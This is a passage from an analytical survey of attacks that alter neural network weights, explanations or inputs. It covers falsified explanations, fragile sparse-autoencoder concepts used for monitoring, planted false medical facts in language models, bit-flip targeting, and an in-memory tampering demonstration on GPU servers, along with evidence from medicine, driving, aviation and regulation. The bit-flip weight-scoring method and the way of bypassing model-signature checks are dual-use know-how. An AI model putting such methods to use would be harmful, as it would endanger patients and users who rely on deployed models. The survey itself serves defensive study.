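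Comparing explanation methods could expose an attacker who prepared for only one of them, but an attacker who expects the comparison can add a term to the training objective for each method. Anders and colleagues altered a network so that one set of weights falsified the explanations from three related methods. Noppel and colleagues suggest combining methods as a possible defence, but they tested neither this defence nor an attack on several methods at once. There is little reason yet to treat agreement between methods as proof that an explanation has not been falsified.

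### Newer interpretability tools

The concepts that sparse autoencoders find in language models have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to the input could manipulate the concepts in most of the scenarios they tested, while the language model's own activations hardly changed. They conclude that sparse autoencoders may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing to remove noise. Their attack changes the input, so it doesn't show how easily someone could falsify the concepts by retraining the language model.

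Attacks on image explanations have also become simpler. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a single-step attack that doesn't need the model's parameters. The attack blends other image content into the picture, which disrupts the explanation but hardly changes the prediction scores.

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary text, which an attacker can manipulate more directly. *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to get people to accept a wrong answer by making its explanation more persuasive. The attacker might retrain the model, alter its instructions, or control the software that passes its text to the user. In the last case, the model's parameters and outputs can be unchanged, so checking the model file would not reveal the attack.

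## Evidence from medicine, driving and other safety-critical uses

There is no well-documented case of an attacker injuring someone by changing the parameters of a neural network. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations on models that no patient or passenger relied on. Some also comes from accidents caused by faults in conventional software and from experiments on whether people notice when a model is wrong.

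### False facts in medical language models

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to make it state a false biomedical fact. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts. The altered models repeated the falsehoods in their answers but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

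Methods for editing facts often change a single layer, using a close variant of the smallest-change formula, ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖². Here z is the layer's input when the model reads, for example, a drug's name, and d is the change in the layer's output that makes the model complete the sentence wrongly. If another drug's name produces an input vector with the same length as z and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, the layer's output for that drug changes by only a tenth of d. This helps explain how a model can be wrong about one drug while its test scores stay the same.

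In a model with seven billion parameters, 1.1% is about 77 million weights. Changing that many would require write access to the model's file or administrator rights on the machine that runs it; a few Rowhammer bit flips would not be enough.

An attacker can also change the weights by training the model further on harmful examples. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models often gave plausible medical reasons for their wrong answers, which would make the errors harder for a non-specialist to spot. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that this kind of training barely affected scores on medical benchmarks but noticeably shifted the weights. That shift might help a defender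 who knows what the weights should look like after honest training, but a hospital that buys a finished model usually doesn't know this.

These experiments show that someone with write access can insert dangerous advice that ordinary tests miss, but not how often a doctor or pharmacist would act on it.

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with less access. Their example is a hospital that keeps its model's weights and patient data private but uses a publicly known design. The attacker studies a public model of the same design to find the layer that most changes the spread of the numbers passing through it. They score each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the length of the vector of inputs it receives, and test bit flips in the highest-scoring weights. They then flip the bits at the same locations in the hospital's model.

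Almalky and colleagues tested six open language models, stored in 8 or 4 bits, and found that the same locations in their parameters remained vulnerable after further training for a different task, much as Hong and colleagues had found for image classifiers. A hospital that adapts a public model to its own records, for example, may therefore inherit the model's weaknesses. The tests used public models and datasets and did not include any medical systems.

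### The chest-pain demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changed a language model's weights after an Nvidia platform had loaded them into memory. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home rather than seek immediate care. In another test, it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

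The attacker first needs control of a privileged part of the server. In *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, Kalaycı (2026) names two possibilities: the data processing unit, which handles network and storage traffic, and the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Some security protections must also be off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

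This attacker, like an intruder with administrator rights, can write any value to any weight. Error-correcting code does not prevent this, because the memory handles the change as an ordinary write and updates its check bits to match. Nvidia signs the models it distributes so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deployment, but this attack happens after that check. *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls the result an "integrity gap" between the model the owner checked and the one producing the answers.

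Eclypsium considers a server's host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest target, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. The company also warns that a subtle change could make a programming assistant write insecure code, which might cause wider harm than a single piece of bad medical advice.

Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. The company has also promoted a new security platform for AI agents. Johnson (2026) appears to have described the same platform in *As AI world debates security, NVIDIA releases open source tools for agents* a month before the demonstration, so it was not a fix developed in response.

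Nvidia's reply is compatible with the demonstration, since the attack requires protections to be off. The practical risk depends on how many servers run with them off. Eclypsium says the protections' effectiveness depends on how owners configure and use them. Schneier, writing about the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, noted that the IOMMU's limits on memory access are off by default on many machines.

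Eclypsium sells security for AI data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. It also joined Nvidia's start-up programme in December 2025, and its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with Nvidia. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Their view supports the claim that the attack works, but not any particular estimate of how often criminals could use it.

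The chest-pain answer is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could produce such advice or how many other answers would change. The harm would depend on where the model was used, since a person alone at home might follow advice that a nurse in an emergency department might overrule.

### Altered CT images

Medical studies of altered inputs are more common than studies of altered parameters. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues tested a network that helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT scans (*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, 2026). A lower dose is safer for the patient but makes the image noisier. The network estimates whether faint objects are still visible, so staff don't need to rate thousands of images by eye.

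The images showed a plastic block, called a phantom, containing cylinders between 3 and 7 millimetres wide. People had rated each image from 0 (no object present) to 3 (object certainly present) and marked the object's location. The network learned to imitate both the rating and the location. Balli and colleagues then attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters:

| Attack | Rating changed | Location changed |
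|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | Up to 75% | About 25% for small changes, 42% for moderate ones |
| Search for the smallest effective change | Close to 50% | Close to 50% |

People could not see the changes that produced the 75% figure, so the network's ratings were fragile. But any change of rating counted as a success, including a drop from "certainly present" to the next level down, and the attacks did not try to push ratings in a particular direction. To make a hospital choose too low a dose, an attacker would have to make the network consistently rate faint objects as easier to see than they are.

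Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the search-based attack on ratings to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered location. The network performed its normal task as well as before, although adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. Balli and colleagues also compared the images before and after the attacks. Most overall image statistics stayed stable, but certain measures of fine texture changed consistently when an attack succeeded. This fits the idea that networks rely on faint patterns that people don't notice.

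The study used no patient images. An attacker would also need to alter scans inside the hospital's system, and someone with that access might find it easier to change the dose settings directly. The study is most useful as a test of how far staff can trust the network's ratings when images differ slightly from those used in training.

### Faults in driving systems

Several other things would have to go wrong before a misclassified photograph of a traffic sign led to a crash. A car sees the same sign in many frames, may have a map of speed limits, and combines its cameras with other sensors.

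Researchers have to run the whole system, usually in simulation, to measure the effect on driving. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, using driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Injecting random faults for several weeks produced no safety-critical errors. The researchers then used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults would be dangerous in which traffic situations, and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

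As with bit flips in a classifier, random faults are a poor test of what an attacker could do. But Jha and colleagues mainly corrupted values passed between parts of the software, such as a measured distance or a throttle command, rather than a network's stored weights.

An altered weight could be more or less dangerous than other faults in a driving system. The system recalculates its decisions many times a second, so an error in a single frame often disappears before the car responds. An altered weight stays in place and can cause the same error in every frame. But a weight deep inside a network may have no effect on the car's path, while a false throttle command affects it directly.

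Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, can contain some parameter faults. Suppose separate networks for a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and a radar each give a positive score if a pedestrian is ahead. A simple system might add the scores, or let each network cast one vote:

| Situation | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Adding scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
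| No fault | 3 | 2 | 1 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Large fault in the camera network | −1,000 | 2 | 1 | Clear road | Pedestrian |
| Fault in a layer that all three share | −3 | −2 | −1 | Clear road | Clear road |

Voting limits the influence of a damaged network, while adding the networks' outputs lets one huge value override the others. Neither method helps if the fault is in a part that every sensor depends on. Many modern systems combine sensor data inside one large network, which can improve accuracy but leaves fewer independent parts to compare. Voting can also let two poor sensors outvote a good one in fog or at night.

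An attacker may also fool several sensors with one altered object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects whose shapes made them hard for both cameras and lidar to detect. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across different objects and fusion methods, and caused a collision in every simulated run with one industry-grade driving system. They also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with real sensors. The collisions were only simulated, but the result is strong evidence against assuming that two kinds of sensor will fail independently.

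### Redundancy in aircraft

Aircraft have relied on redundant computers for decades. Suppose each of three flight computers has a 1 in 100,000 chance per flight of a dangerous memory error. If the errors are independent and the computers vote, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 × (1/100,000)², or 3 in 10 billion. Voting does not help if maintenance staff load the same altered file onto all three, because the computers will then agree on the same wrong output.

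Having several units may not protect against a fault in one of them if the software combines their data badly. In 2008, one of three air-data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent brief false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The flight-control software had a rule for ignoring such readings, but it failed when two came about 1.2 seconds apart. The aircraft pitched down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators never established the cause of the faulty readings.

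Memory corruption became a concern again in October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 briefly lost altitude without any command from the pilots and several people went to hospital. Airbus announced the following month that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airlines had to update about 6,000 aircraft, most by returning to an earlier software version. The aircraft had more than one flight-control computer, and the pilots landed safely, so redundancy seems to have limited the harm without preventing it.

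Both aircraft's flight controls ran on the kinds of computer that would store a neural network's parameters, so they are relevant even though they used no network and nobody attacked them. An engineer who adds a network to such a system can't assume that its existing redundancy will handle every fault.

Prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have received unusually careful checking. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested formal verification on 45 of these networks, which replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with less than three megabytes of parameters. Among other properties, the researchers proved that many of the networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

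These proofs apply only to the exact parameters the researchers checked. One flipped bit produces a different network, for which the proof may no longer hold. This risk is easier to manage because the networks are small. A computer can repeatedly hash three megabytes during a flight and compare the result with a trusted hash.

Using different networks on different computers would make a single altered file less dangerous, because an attacker would have to change each network separately. This approach would offer less protection against altered inputs, because an input that causes an error in one network often causes errors in others.

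### Whether people notice a wrong model

Doctors, pilots and other users are often the last safeguard. They can't see a flipped bit, so they would have to notice that a prediction was wrong. Explanations might help them if these revealed poor reasoning by the model.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw each patient's history and chest X-ray, and some cases included a model's prediction. One group also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

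Some of the models were deliberately biased. For example, one gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Without a model, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy, no heat map | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
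| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the eleven-point loss caused by the biased models by about two points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Some of the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones, but most clinicians did not treat this as a reason to reject the prediction. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result.

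A targeted parameter attack would make a model consistently wrong about one group of patients, and this study is the closest available test of that situation. However, it was an online exercise with a few written cases. In a hospital, clinicians can examine the patient, order more tests and ask colleagues. But they also have less time, and they may trust a model that has been right for months more than one they first saw in a survey.

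Experienced reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but not well enough to make human review a dependable safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study did not include explanations, so it does not show whether explanations would have helped the radiologists resist wrong suggestions.

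People may miss a model's errors even when they can read the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran several experiments in which a total of 3,800 people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a simple formula with its weights, while others saw only the predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the model had badly misjudged an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

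The result weakens the argument that an operator will catch an error simply because the model is readable, although the participants were laypeople and errors in pricing don't injure anyone. Readability may help an engineer who inspects a formula before deployment more than someone who must judge one prediction after another.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, as well as many medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot does not automatically qualify just because someone asks it about chest pain.

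Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions describing the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known circumstances that could affect them. The article does not require an interpretable model. A provider could probably rely partly on post-hoc explanations, but a provider that controls the parameters can also falsify them. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

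Article 15 requires robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be resilient to internal errors and faults, for example through redundancy and backup plans. It must also be resilient to attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

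The article's general wording seems to cover bit flips in a running model's parameters, although it doesn't mention such changes specifically. An accidental flip would be an internal fault, and a deliberate one would be an unauthorised attempt to alter the output. Technical standards would have to specify how many flips a system must withstand and how often an operator must check the weights, because the article does not.

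Under the original timetable, these articles would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the standards were not ready. In 2026, the Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Cars and civil aircraft mostly fall outside these articles because they have their own safety laws. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires car manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks. Its list of threats includes unauthorised changes to the configuration parameters of key functions, such as brake data and the threshold for deploying an airbag. These parameters are settings rather than neural network weights,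 but the danger is very similar.

In the United States, makers of internet-connected medical devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will handle cybersecurity weaknesses. FDA guidance issued in 2023 and updated in 2025 recommends that manufacturers protect data needed for safe operation and verify the integrity of code while it runs. The recommendation on data should cover a network's parameters, since safe operation depends on them. A narrow reading of the recommendation on code would leave them out, because an attacker can change every weight without altering the code.

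A separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025, on AI in medical devices, lists threats such as poisoned data, model theft and inputs designed to evade a model, but not memory faults that alter a deployed model's weights. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but companies have good reason to follow it when they seek approval.

NIST's taxonomy has the closest term for this problem, "model poisoning", in which an attacker modifies a model's parameters to add malicious behaviour. It mainly covers models that several parties train together and tampering by suppliers, with much less on flipped bits in a running machine. The taxonomy gives engineers a common vocabulary for these attacks, but it is voluntary and does not require anyone to prevent them.
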